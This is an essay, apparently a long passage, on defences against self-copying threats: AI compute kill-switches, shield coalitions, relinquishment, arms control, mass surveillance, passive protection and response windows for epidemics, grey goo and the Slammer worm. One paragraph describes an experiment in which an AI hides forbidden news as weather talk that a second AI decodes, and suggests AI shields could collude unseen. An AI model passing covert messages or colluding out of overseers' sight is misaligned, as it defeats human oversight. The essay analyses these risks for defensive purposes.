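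AI is the hardest case for d/acc. In 2023 Buterin suggested building AI as tools rather than independent agents, then linking people and machines more and more closely. Critics concerned with AI safety replied that this might take fifty years, while superintelligence might arrive within six, so someone also had to slow down the dangerous work. Buterin called this the most compelling argument against his essay, and in 2025 he answered it with two measures.

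The first is legal liability, mostly for the users of AI but also for the companies that build or supply it. He would also hold liable the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe. That would give companies a reason to fix insecure computers, which Peterson, Miller and Duettmann say are now cheaper for them to tolerate. He accepted that liability would do little about armies, which he considered the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

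The second measure, for use if liability is not enough, is the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would contain a component that stops them unless three international bodies, at least one independent of any military, all sign an approval every week. The same signatures would cover every chip, so the three bodies could not switch off one country and spare another. Even so, control would be centralized, and any one of the three could halt most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. Buterin excluded consumer devices to limit the harm. His willingness to consider the measure suggests that decentralized defence becomes much harder when the threat may arrive within a few years.

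### Could a coalition seize the whole?

The force that can subdue one rogue shield could also subdue an innocent one. Suppose there are ten equally strong shields, and that overpowering a defender takes three times the defender's force. Nine shields can subdue one rogue and eight can subdue two, but seven cannot subdue three. A rogue coalition would need eight members to subdue the remaining two. If between three and seven shields go rogue, neither side can defeat the other.

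If there are n equal shields and an attacker needs a times the defender's force, a coalition can seize the rest once it has at least a × n/(1 + a) members. So as long as attackers need much more force than defenders, the network can restrain a rogue without letting a small group take control, though it does not protect the minority from a large enough majority.

The calculation assumes that members are equally strong, which is far from true today. The Foresight Institute acknowledges that the United States dominates militarily, that China is rising, and that both would have to give up considerable power to reach a balanced order. If one member held most of the force, the network would in effect be a single shield, because the other members could watch it but not stop it.

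The calculation also assumes that shields do not conspire unnoticed. The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* describes an experiment by De Witt and colleagues, who gave an AI secret bad news about Microsoft and told it not to disclose the news, but let it talk about the weather. When asked for investment advice, the AI wrote about clouds on the horizon. This meant nothing to human readers, but a second AI correctly understood it as a warning. Shields run by AI might coordinate in the same way while their owners believed the shields were checking one another.

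A coalition has already overridden the rules on Ethereum, the kind of system the institute cites as a model. In 2016 a hacker exploited a flaw in the DAO, an investment fund run by software on the network, and took about $60 million. Most participants then adopted a new version of Ethereum that reversed the theft. Peterson and colleagues called this a terrible precedent, though many people would call it just, because a majority that can return stolen money can also take money from its rightful owners. Those who disagreed with the change could keep running the old version, and some did, but people living under a physical shield would not have that option.

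The institute's main reply is that constitutions face the same problem and sometimes handle it. The designers of the US Constitution set institutions against one another, and Peterson and colleagues judge that the Constitution kept most of its integrity for 150 years and has kept much of it since. They accept that checks and balances slow a government down, but think the added safety is worth the delay. Delay is easier to justify in a legislature than in a shield against something that doubles every few days.

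### If attack becomes cheap

The same formula gives a discouraging result if attackers gain the advantage. If an attacker needs only half the defender's force, four shields out of ten can seize the other six. If a ninth is enough, any single shield can seize the other nine, and each has reason to move first. An attacker who only wants to destroy may need even less.

Buterin proposes preventing this situation by making defence easier beforehand. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast, he added that strong defences in some fields can compensate when attackers have the advantage in another. Cannons defeated castles, for example, but it isn't clear that physical warfare as a whole favours attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. This compensation works only when an attacker has to win in several fields, since excellent computer security does not stop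 a virus from infecting people's lungs.

The institute finds only moderate comfort in history. By its account, the order that followed the Peace of Westphalia of 1648 kept dozens of military powers in balance for centuries and then collapsed. None of those powers could have killed everyone. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post inviting proposals for the institute's grants, concedes that a world with many powerful AI systems might face constant takeover attempts and civilization-threatening attacks by small groups. It claims only that such a world might be the lesser evil and deserves more study.

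The Foresight Institute's last reply is that automated surveillance and enforcement are coming anyway, because they are cheaper than police and soldiers. If so, refusing to design a shield with internal controls would leave people with a shield that has none. Anyone who thinks governments can still decline to build such systems has little reason to accept this argument.

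## The case against active shields

Opponents of active shields think governments can still decline to build them, but they disagree about what to do instead. Some would stop the most dangerous research, some would limit weapons by treaty, some would have a strong authority catch attackers before they act, and some would rely on passive protection. Few reject all automated defences, and some of their proposals would require them.

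### Giving up the dangerous research

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, argued in his Wired essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (2000) for giving up certain research. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because the products of all three could copy themselves. Like Drexler, he thought these technologies would be harder to contain than nuclear weapons, because companies were developing them for profit and anyone could copy the knowledge.

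Joy considered settling other planets, but thought this would abandon most people and that the danger might follow the settlers. He quoted the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who had heard American officials discuss missile defence. Clarke thought a total defence might be possible in a century or so, but he expected the technology to yield weapons so terrible that nobody would bother with missiles. Joy thought Drexler's shield had a similar flaw, because nothing could prevent it from attacking the living world it was supposed to protect. He also thought that shields against engineered germs and robots would come too late, and that developing them would have side effects at least as dangerous as the threats.

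Joy therefore proposed relinquishment, or limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His main precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. Officials had realized that the weapons would take enormous effort to create but that terrorists and hostile states could then easily copy them. Joy wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, in laboratories and online, together with an oath for scientists and a duty to expose violations. He accepted that people would lose some privacy, and that inspection becomes harder the more the forbidden work resembles legitimate work.

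The precedent is weaker than Joy suggested. Hughes (2007) points out in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* that the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. The treaty had no inspectors, and talks on adding them collapsed in 2001, when the American government objected that inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets. The United States was probably still right to end its own programme, since its weapons could have leaked, but this did not make the Soviet Union stop.

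Later in 2000, Joy sharpened his objection in response to Freitas, who had proposed defences against runaway nanomachines. Freitas (2006) quotes him in *Molecular Manufacturing* as calling any such shield "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it".

The novelist John Robert Marlow tried to find a better alternative to Drexler's active shield, but his proposal was also an active shield and carried the danger he objected to. In *The Superswarm Option*, Marlow (2004) called Drexler's idea "seemingly suicidal" and put forward for discussion a swarm of defensive nanomachines spread through the air, the oceans and the rock below. Each machine would constantly signal that all was well, and its neighbours would attack it if the signals stopped. There would be no central command, so that healthy parts of the swarm could destroy defective ones. Marlow admitted that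 if the whole swarm went wrong, it would destroy the Earth from everywhere at once.

Freitas and Merkle reply that relinquishment would make the world more dangerous. They expect bans to fail and to slow responsible groups more than reckless ones, so attackers would meet no defence. They quote the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who noted that Britain barred private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875 and that German missiles later hit London. The example proves little, because the German rockets came from a large army programme and the British law restricted only private experimenters.

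Their argument is strongest when attackers already have what they need, because stopping research then hurts only the defenders. It is weaker for technology that nobody has built. If assemblers need decades of open research by thousands of scientists, a halt would also slow the attackers, who depend on that research.

Supporters of shields also disputed Joy's fear that a laboratory accident could release grey goo. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a policy group that Freitas and Merkle quote, listed five abilities that a runaway replicator would have to combine in one tiny package: moving, protecting itself with a shell, carrying its own blueprints, digesting whatever it found and building copies. A factory's machines would be inert when unplugged, so the group ruled out an accident but not a deliberate design.

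The two sides ended up closer than they began. Freitas had proposed an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage and copy themselves, while allowing simulations and safer factories. In 2003 Joy said that people should do what they could to "give the good guys a head start". In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) had called the new technologies inevitable and argued for guidelines and oversight instead of relinquishment, yet in 2005 he and Joy jointly condemned the publication of the 1918 flu genome. The two sides still disagreed about whether the head start should include a shield.

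### Limiting the arms race by treaty

Where Joy feared accidents and terrorists, Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, worried about governments. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), he argued that self-copying factories would make both arms races and crises unstable. In Cold War strategy, an arms race is unstable if building faster than a rival brings a real advantage, and a crisis is unstable if attacking first does.

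Gubrud supposed that such factories could double in as little as fifteen minutes. A country that started an hour after its rival would then be four doublings behind and have a sixteenth of the rival's strength. He thought that even an advantage of a few to one might be enough for a successful first strike. Growth would stop when both countries ran short of materials or energy, perhaps within hours, and the late starter would then catch up. The leader would therefore have a strong reason to use its advantage before then.

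The danger would continue after the build-up ended. Small weapons from both sides would mingle throughout the oceans and in orbit, and one side could order all its weapons there to attack the nearest enemy at the same instant. No warning could travel faster than light, so the closer together the weapons were, the less time the victim would have. Countries might also send insect-sized devices across borders to spy on or disable weapons, and the victim could not easily tell spying from the start of a war.

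If Gubrud is right, one country's mass production of a shield would look to its rivals like the start of a war. He also thought it unlikely that any country would gain the decisive lead that Drexler's plan assumes. Even if a democracy did, he thought, its leaders would probably not attack a large rival that had not provoked them.

These conclusions depend heavily on how fast automated factories can double. If doubling took a year, a day's delay would leave a country only about 0.2% weaker, and diplomats would have time to work. Gubrud thought advanced AI could create the same problem without nanotechnology by automating factories and armies, but he expected ordinary factories to copy themselves much more slowly.

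His first remedy was for countries to agree not to build huge arsenals or the facilities for making them, and to allow monitoring on their territory. He thought inspectors could verify this, because production on that scale would be hard to hide. He also wanted a ban on weapons in space, further nuclear disarmament and early agreement on who owns resources in space and the sea. Ultimately he saw no alternative to "a single global regime" for security, with countries keeping their own local laws. He recognized that this would be politically difficult, because arms control is easiest in peacetime, when the public is least worried about war.

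Sean Howard made a related argument in 2002 for the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, when he called for an "inner space treaty" covering nanotechnology. He noted that an adversary would struggle to tell defensive uses from offensive ones. His example was a planned American uniform that would block biological weapons and heal its wearer. By making soldiers safer, it might also make their commanders more willing to attack.

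Hughes, a sociologist at Trinity College in Connecticut, thought treaties needed to be enforced by international agencies that could inspect private and military laboratories and impose penalties, from economic sanctions to military force. He cited a proposal by the Harvard biologist George Church to fit every DNA synthesizer with an electronic locator, program it to refuse dangerous sequences and allow sales only to approved laboratories. Hughes also wanted to tax companies developing risky technologies to pay for protective research, because he saw little private profit in preventing a hypothetical catastrophe.

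Hughes acknowledged that enforcement had gone badly. The United States and Russia had refused "anytime, anywhere" inspections in their nuclear treaties of the early 1990s, and the United Nations could not compel Sudan to admit investigators. Like Peterson and colleagues, he expected inspectors to miss small biology laboratories, and he thought AI research had no facility to inspect. He proposed automated global monitoring and "active immune system defenses" against nanomachines, robots and machine intelligence as part of the treaty system.

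Supporters of shields reply, as Drexler did, that inspectors would miss small-scale work. The Foresight writers expect a strong enforcer to attract people who want power. Drexler nevertheless moved towards Gubrud's position. In a 2004 paper, he and Chris Phoenix recommended considering dangerous nanotechnology mainly as a matter of military competition and arms control.

### Catching attackers before they act

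*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom argues that humanity cannot un-invent a technology, and that it has survived so far more through luck than careful policy.

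To show what a black ball would be like, Bostrom imagined that anyone could make a nuclear bomb by passing a current through metal placed between two sheets of glass. Scientists could not keep this secret for long, because explaining the danger to colleagues would spread the knowledge, and others would rediscover it anyway. If a government closed physics departments, curious students would work out why, and some people would hide glass and batteries if it tried to confiscate them. He thought that many cities would be lost even in the optimistic version.

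He hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in the world's economic output that lasts over a decade. As he describes today's world, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, countries cannot reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so would badly harm them.

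He distinguished four types of vulnerability. In Type-1, individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction, as with the imaginary glass-and-metal bomb. In Type-2a, powerful states gain a strong incentive to use devastating weapons, for example because striking first is safe, the situation Gubrud feared. In Type-2b, very many people each gain from doing slight damage that adds up to a disaster, as in a much worse version of global warming. In Type-0, a technology has a hidden danger, and its inventors cause a disaster by accident.

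Type-1 would be so hard to manage because police would have to stop almost every attempt to cause a global disaster. Suppose a million people could each cause one, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any year. The chance that at least one tries is 63% a year. If police stop 99% of attempts, the annual risk falls to about 1%, but the risk over a century is still 63%. To reduce that to about 1%, police would have to stop 99.99% of attempts.

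Bostrom considered four ways to stabilize such a world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, effective preventive policing and effective global governance. He thought general limits on technology were unpromising but favoured narrow ones, such as having a few closely monitored companies supply DNA instead of selling synthesizers to everyone. He thought civilization would need real-time worldwide surveillance to protect itself against the whole range of dangers from small groups, in some cases before anyone had invented the dangerous technology. He imagined everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while software looked for suspicious behaviour and alerted human officers.

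That system would be close to an active shield, but its targets would be people instead of replicators.

Bostrom claimed only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis was false, but critics have objected to where it leads. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treated his plan as if he had offered it as a cure for everything. A commenter replied that Bostrom discusses the dangers of surveillance and world government, and that the case for them is only as strong as the probability that the hypothesis is true. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance. Other critics doubt that many people want to cause a global catastrophe. This matters a great deal in the arithmetic above, because if only a thousand people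 had the means, the annual risk would be 0.1% without any policing.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, objected to the urn metaphor itself. He argued that inventions do not come out at random, because each depends on earlier ones, and that researchers could therefore map possible technologies and find the dangerous ones in advance. He accepted that such a map would be enormously complex. It could also help an attacker, so someone would have to decide who may see it.

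Ćirković also suspected that surveillance and policing might create enemies. He named this effect after Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. If surveillance doubled the number of people who wanted to destroy civilization, it would have to halve the share who succeed to leave the risk unchanged. The novel is not evidence of how often this happens, and he offered the idea as an addition to Bostrom's framework rather than a refutation.

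Supporters of shields can best reply with Bostrom's own point that a vulnerability can close when protection becomes affordable. If a shield could reliably stop an engineered germ, governments would have less reason to watch everyone who might make one. But Bostrom thought such protection may be impossible for some weapons, perhaps including nuclear ones.

### Protection that does not need to recognize the threat

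An air filter does not have to recognize threats, so it cannot mistake a harmless person for one. An attacker also cannot evade it by changing a germ's genes, but might choose a germ that spreads by another route.

If an infected person breathes virus into a room at a steady rate, the amount in the air settles at a level inversely proportional to how quickly the room clears it. In a room that replaces its air twice an hour, filters that added the equivalent of six air changes an hour would cut the virus in the air to about a quarter. Filtering helps people across the room more than people talking face to face.

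Suppose each infected person infects three others, 80% of infections happen in rooms with shared air, and clean air prevents three-quarters of those. Each person would then infect 1.2 others. One initial case would lead to about six new cases in the tenth round of infection, instead of about 59,000. The outbreak would still grow, but it would take about six times as long to double. For a disease that would otherwise spread from each person to two others, clean air would reduce that number to 0.8, and the outbreak would die out.

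Far-ultraviolet light could clean air faster than most filters. The light, usually around 222 nanometres, can damage microbes but barely penetrates the outer layers of skin and eyes, so lamps can run while people are in the room. In 2022 Eadie and colleagues tested the lamps in a room-sized chamber and cut airborne bacteria by more than 98%, equivalent to about 184 air changes an hour. The lamps cost hundreds of dollars each and produce some ozone, which irritates the lungs and makes ventilation more important.

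Evidence that germicidal light prevents illness is much weaker. In a 2025 trial in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Shoubridge and colleagues installed an older type of lamp, which emits a longer wavelength than far-ultraviolet lamps, in four Australian care homes and compared periods with and without the light. Respiratory infections were about 9% lower with the light, but that difference could easily have been chance. In a second analysis covering the whole trial, the reduction was about 12%. Residents infect one another at close range and in places the lamps do not reach. The trial provides little evidence about far-ultraviolet light throughout a building, but it shows that results in a test chamber can differ greatly from results in daily life.

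Protective equipment works in all of those places if people wear it. American workplace rules assume that a properly fitted half-face respirator lets in at most a tenth of airborne particles. Reusable models cost a few tens of dollars, so a government could stockpile them for essential workers before an attack. Someone still has to tell people when to put them on, and nobody can wear one all day, every day.

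Software offers the best recent evidence that passive protection can work at scale. Many serious flaws occur when programs read or write the wrong part of a computer's memory, and languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors automatically. In *Rust in Android*, published in November 2025, Google reported that such errors made up less than 20% of the vulnerabilities in its Android phone software, down from 76% in 2019. It estimated that its Rust code had about a thousand times fewer of these errors per line than its older C and C++ code. Google's engineers also spent about 25% less time reviewing Rust changes and had to undo them about a quarter as often, so the safer code seems to have taken less work to maintain. The comparison is imperfect because new and old code do different jobs.

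Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. The usual example is seL4, the program that Peterson and colleagues admired. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann wrote in a December 2025 essay that the proof took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code, or roughly half a working day per line. He predicted that AI would make such proofs much cheaper, since a simple program can check a proof even if an AI wrote it. People would still have to write the right specification, and neither method stops an employee from giving away a password.

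Passive protection can also alarm rivals. Gubrud pointed out that nanotechnology might let a country dig deep shelters for its whole population within days. The shelters would harm nobody, but a country that could survive a nuclear war would be less afraid to start one.

Supporters of shields mostly welcome passive protection but object to relying on it alone. A filter does not reveal that an attack is under way, and it cannot help someone who is already infected. A determined attacker can look for an unprotected route, such as food, water or insects. Clean air and respirators would not protect forests, crops or oceans, where the replicators Drexler feared would find most of their food.

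## Whether detection and response can outrun a replicator

Outdoors, where filters are no use, a defender has to find replicators and stop them before they become too numerous. The defender can calculate how much time there is in the same way whether the replicator is a virus, a computer worm or a nanomachine.

### The condition for success

An equivalent form of the doubling formula N × 2^(t/T) is N × e^(t/τ), where e is about 2.718. The growth time τ (the Greek letter tau) is how long the population takes to become e times larger, about 1.44 doubling times. Let D be the smallest population that a defender can detect, and C the critical size beyond which nothing can stop it. The population grows from D to C when e^(t/τ) equals C/D, so the response window is

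W = τ × ln(C/D)

where ln is the natural logarithm. In other words, the window is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings between D and C. The defender needs to sense the threat, decide what to do and deploy a response in less time than that.

Suppose an infection doubles every three days, health services notice it when one person in 10,000 is infected, and hospitals collapse when one in ten is. C/D is then 1,000, or almost exactly ten doublings, so the window is about 30 days. The formula with τ also gives about 30 days (4.33 days × 6.91). Growth slows as the infection runs out of people to infect, but this adds less than half a day by the time one in ten is infected.

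Three days is a realistic doubling time. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues found in *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (2021) that confirmed cases in Europe doubled every three days on average before countries imposed restrictions. Early estimates from China had suggested six or seven days. A government that relied on the seven-day estimate would have expected a window of 70 days, more than twice as long as it had.

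Detection at one in 10,000 is an assumption, and real surveillance may do much worse. Pellis and colleagues found that a newly infected person typically took at least nine days to fall ill and reach hospital. When most counted cases come from hospitals, the count lags the outbreak by about three doublings, so the true number of infections is about eight times higher. By the time the count reaches one in 10,000, nine of the 30 days have passed.

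The same delay makes it hard to see whether a response is working. On 13 March 2020 the British government told people with symptoms to isolate, but daily cases rose about eightfold over the next nine days. A government that waited to see whether each measure worked before trying another could try only two in the remaining 21 days.

A modelling study, *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions*, simulated a government that adjusted restrictions according to case counts. When rapid public testing cut the delay in those counts from 14 days to two, total cases fell by 80%, and restrictions were slightly looser on average.

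### How fast nanomachines could spread

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated how quickly runaway nanomachines could consume the living world. He estimated that the simplest one able to survive in the wild would have about 70 million atoms and two arms that each place about a million molecules a second. It might copy itself in about 100 seconds, whereas the fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes. Faster arms might cut the nanomachine's copying time to a second, but they would run hotter and make more mistakes, so he thought that speed was probably unachievable.

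If nothing else held them back, the descendants of one such machine could use up the carbon in all living things in about two hours. Machines released in one place would take about three weeks to spread around the world on the wind, but an attacker who released them at a million sites could cut that to 40 minutes. A shortage of sulphur might slow copying by a factor of up to 41, although better designs might need less sulphur.

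Freitas relied mainly on a different limit, heat. Drexler had estimated that straightforward methods of building with carbon release about 100 megajoules per kilogram of product. Living things weigh about 5 × 10^15 kilograms, so converting them all would release about 5 × 10^23 joules. The Earth radiates more heat into space as it warms. In Freitas's simplified model, 4°C of warming lets the planet shed an extra 10^16 watts, about a thousand times the power that humanity generated at the time. At that rate, shedding the heat from the conversion would take 5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 20 months. He chose 4°C because he thought climate scientists would notice that much warming immediately.

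Replicators could finish sooner by heating the planet more. If they warmed it by about 19°C, they would reach the heat limit when they weighed only 0.001% as much as all living things. If they started out evenly spread, they would reach it in less than two hours. The remaining 17 or so doublings would each take roughly twice as long as the one before, about seven months in total. Without the heat limit, they would take 20 minutes.

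An attacker could try to hide by growing so slowly that satellites detected no unusual warmth. Freitas calculated that such an attack would take many years. To outpace plant regrowth, the machines would have to consume between 0.4% and 10% of all living matter every year. He recommended constant infrared monitoring from satellites to catch fast attacks, and direct sampling of land, sea and air to catch slow ones.

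The machines could also multiply on something lifeless first, such as methane trapped in ice on the sea floor. Freitas calculated that thermometers could detect them there once they weighed about 20,000 tonnes in total, by which point they would have used less than a billionth of the available carbon. On bare rock they would depend on sunlight and need about 2.6 years to weigh as much as all living things.

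### Replicators in the air

Airborne replicators would leave much less time. Freitas imagined machines the size of fine dust, powered by sunlight and made almost entirely from the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air. Enough of them would block out the Sun. They would copy themselves fairly slowly, because air contains little carbon dioxide and a tiny machine catches little light. Each would also need a graphite shield against ultraviolet damage. He calculated that the smallest practical machine would have a radius of 275 nanometres and a growth time of about 2,750 seconds (46 minutes).

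Starting from one machine, the dust would block 1% of sunlight after 1.85 days and all of it after two days. Instruments could already detect a 1% change in sunlight, which would leave about 3.5 hours (2,750 × ln(100) seconds) to respond before the dust blocked all of it. Growth would then stop being exponential, since machines in the shade cannot copy themselves. They would need another 72 days to use up the rest of the carbon in the air.

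Freitas proposed cleaning the air with defensive machines that do not copy themselves. A million launch sites, about one per town, would each send up 88 kilograms of them to form a planet-wide net with holes 460 nanometres across. The net would sweep the whole atmosphere in about 24 hours. That is nearly seven times the response window, so the dust would darken the sky before the sweep was finished. Freitas expected the defenders to catch up after that, because the dust would no longer be growing exponentially. He also thought a much denser filter might sweep the atmosphere in 15 minutes.

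The net would have to catch almost every machine. If one in a thousand escaped into clear sunlight, the population would return to its former size in a little over five hours.

Better sensors would add only hours to the response window. Freitas noted that monitors in computer-chip factories could count as few as ten dust particles per cubic metre. A similar instrument might detect the replicators at less than a hundred-millionth of the amount needed to block the Sun. Although this would be a million times more sensitive than detecting a 1% dimming, it would lengthen the window only from 3.5 hours to about 14. The instrument would also have to distinguish a handful of machines from some 20 million ordinary particles in each cubic metre of country air.

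### Destroying them fast enough

A defence that arrives in time still has to destroy replicators faster than they multiply. Freitas wrote the condition for holding their numbers steady as

mass of defenders ≥ (time to destroy ÷ time to replicate) × mass of replicators

where the time to destroy includes the time to find the target. If a defender needs ten seconds per replicator, and a replicator needs 100 seconds to copy itself, the defenders need only a tenth of the replicators' mass.

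Freitas thought defenders would have three advantages while the replicators were still multiplying. Defenders could build and position their machines in advance, those machines would not have to spend effort on copying themselves, and wrecking a complicated machine is easier than building one. A malicious attacker might therefore let the replicators multiply quietly, then order them to stop copying and start killing. After that, he thought, the defenders would keep only the first advantage in full.

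His example was an attack on one person weighing 70 kilograms. About 42 grams of machines could kill the person in a second, but one milligram would take around 60 years if the machines had stopped copying themselves. If they kept doubling every 100 seconds, one milligram would become 42 grams in about 26 minutes.

Finding the replicators would take most of the resources. Freitas calculated what it would take to inspect every living cell on Earth, except bacteria, once a year. He estimated that there are about 3 × 10^26 such cells and allowed 100 seconds for each, which would require 10^21 inspecting machines. Together they would occupy about 1,000 cubic metres, less than half an Olympic swimming pool, and use about 10 gigawatts, or 0.1% of the power humanity then generated. If a large redwood contained one milligram of replicators, the inspectors would find the first replicator within about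 a tenth of a second.

A single replicator would be much harder to find. Suppose its descendants increase by a factor of e every 100 seconds and spread into different cells. The inspectors would typically not find one until there were about 300,000, some 21 minutes after copying began. Doubling the number of inspectors would speed up the discovery by only 69 seconds.

### Guesses and objections

Freitas had good estimates for the amount of living matter and the strength of sunlight, and the physics of how a warm planet radiates heat is well understood. The copying time, the heat released, the time to destroy a replicator and the 100 seconds per cell are much less certain, because they were estimates for machines that no one had built. He also assumed that the defenders' technology would be as advanced as the attackers'.

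The cryptographer Hal Finney, in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (May 2000), praised Freitas for adding numbers to a debate that had too few, but thought his conclusions much too reassuring. He called the 20-month case absurd. It assumes that replicators would try to stay hidden until they had consumed the whole world, but people would notice the loss of a city such as New York.

Robert Bradbury (2000), who had reviewed drafts of the paper and prepared its web version, replied in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* that it was only meant to set limits. He argued that it mattered little whether defenders had seven months or 20, because prepared defenders could respond in days or weeks and unprepared ones would lose either way.

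Finney's strongest objection was to the figure for heat. Drexler's 100 megajoules per kilogram described methods not designed to save energy, but an attacker trying to hide would have good reason to save it. Even plants release only about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they capture. Finney pointed out that at 10 megajoules per kilogram, Freitas's seven months would shrink to about three weeks. Bradbury answered that early nanomachines would be less efficient than living things, which have had billions of years to improve, and that he knew of no way to be both fast and efficient. Processes that waste almost no energy do have to run slowly, but an attacker would not need to get close to that limit. A tenfold improvement would leave only three weeks, and by Bradbury's own estimate, deploying a defence could take most of that time.

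Finney also thought that Freitas had treated detection as the hard part and defence as fairly easy. A fleet that could inspect every cell on Earth would be one of the most advanced uses of nanotechnology imaginable, yet Freitas expected it to face replicators less efficient than plants. Finney predicted that the replicators could destroy the world "ten times over" before the fleet was finished. Bradbury replied that the defence could start with existing satellites that detected heat and unusual gases, then become more sophisticated. This answers fast attacks well, but slow ones might still require the cell-inspecting fleet.

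Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had also commented on Freitas's drafts, largely agreed with Finney. He doubted that military machines would be passive enough for a net to sweep up. He also objected to the assumption that a single broken chemical bond would disable an airborne replicator. That assumption is cautious for showing that nanomachines can work at all, but it risks underestimating how fast an enemy's could spread.

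Tougher machines would need less shielding, so they could be smaller and copy themselves faster. In Freitas's model, copying time is proportional to radius. Without any shield, the radius would be about 59 nanometres instead of 275, and the 3.5-hour window would shrink to about 45 minutes.

### A window too short for people

The Slammer worm began spreading on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft database software. Microsoft had released a fix months earlier, but many people had not installed it. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructs the outbreak from traffic records, including those of an otherwise unused network at the University of Wisconsin. In the first minute, the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second. Within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90% of vulnerable computers, and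 it infected at least 75,000 in total.

Slammer fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes, and an infected computer sent copies to random addresses without waiting for replies. Code Red, a 2001 worm, had to wait for each target to respond, and its numbers doubled about every 37 minutes. After about three minutes, Slammer was probing 55 million addresses a second, and its traffic had used up the capacity of parts of the Internet, which slowed its spread. Without this congestion, the standard growth model predicts that the worm would have spread from one computer to 90% of the 75,000 computers in a little under three minutes.

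A defender who recognized Slammer when it had infected ten computers would have had about 12 doublings, or 101 seconds, to stop it before it infected half of the 75,000. Many network operators actually began blocking the worm within an hour, which was quick for people. Conditions were close to ideal, since the worm was easy to recognize and used a channel that carried little important traffic. The filters relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because Slammer had already infected almost every computer it could.

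Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, concluded that defences against worms like Slammer would have to be automatic. Slammer carried no destructive instructions, yet it disrupted cash machines and the terminals of an emergency call centre. Moore and colleagues warned that a worm could stop spreading after ten minutes and lie dormant. Defenders might then need hours or days to identify the attack, and might never find many of the infected computers.

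An automatic response can still be too slow. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated worms spreading among a population of vulnerable computers based on the Code Red outbreak, which had infected almost 360,000. They defined reaction time as the time needed to detect a worm, inform all the defenders and start blocking. One strategy blocked all traffic from computers known to be infected, and another blocked any message containing the worm's code.

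*Reaction times*, from the Internet research group CAIDA, gives response times for containing a worm that probes ten addresses a second. To limit it to 10% of vulnerable computers after a day, defenders would have to react within 25 minutes if they blocked infected computers, or within three hours if they blocked the code. Blocking the code allows more time because one description covers every copy, whereas a list of infected computers goes out of date with every new infection.

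The response-window formula gives a similar answer for blocking the code. Among 360,000 vulnerable computers, such a worm would double about every 14 minutes and take about 3.5 hours to spread from one computer to 10% of them. The simulations allowed less time because they included outbreaks in which the worm happened to spread quickly at first. *Internet Quarantine* also found that defenders would have to block nearly all paths across the Internet, so a fast defence on a few networks would not be enough.

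Another method is to slow the worm before anyone detects it, by limiting how often each computer contacts machines it has not contacted before. If every computer did this, worms could spread up to ten times more slowly, with little effect on most ordinary use. Growth would still be exponential, but a tenfold slowdown would have stretched Slammer's 101 seconds to about 17 minutes. People would still struggle to respond in that time, but an automatic system might manage.

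### What buys the most time

Making a sensor more sensitive adds a fixed number of doublings to the window. Slowing the replicator's growth lengthens every doubling.

| Threat | Original window | Ten times more sensitive detection | Half the growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic, from 1 in 10,000 infected to 1 in 10 | 30 days | 40 days | 60 days |
| Airborne nanomachines, from 1% to full opacity | 3.5 hours | 5.3 hours | 7 hours |
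| Slammer, from 10 infected computers to 37,500 | 101 seconds | 129 seconds | 202 seconds |

Halving an epidemic's growth rate helps as much as giving health services sensors that detect it when one person in ten million is infected instead of one in 10,000. By Freitas's inequality, doubling the time replicators take to copy themselves also halves the number of defenders needed to hold them steady.

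Passive protection can help active shields work by slowing the replicator, which leaves more time to respond. If clean indoor air made an outbreak take six times as long to double, a 30-day window would become about six months. Limits on how quickly computers contact new machines would similarly slow worms.

Responding faster also helps. In an outbreak that doubles every three days, cutting the response delay from 14 days to two gains as much time as making detection 16 times more sensitive.

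Slowing growth is therefore usually the most valuable improvement, but better sensors can still help, because their sensitivity can sometimes improve a millionfold, as Freitas's dust monitors suggest, and nobody can expect to slow a replicator by that much. More sensitivity stops helping, however, once an attacker can start with more replicators than the defender needs for detection. Before Slammer, researchers had already described "Warhol worms", which would start on computers the attacker had scouted in advance. If a worm as fast as Slammer started on 1,000 computers, defenders would have about 44 seconds to stop it before it reached 37,500, however sensitive their detectors were.

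## What the vertebrate immune system shows

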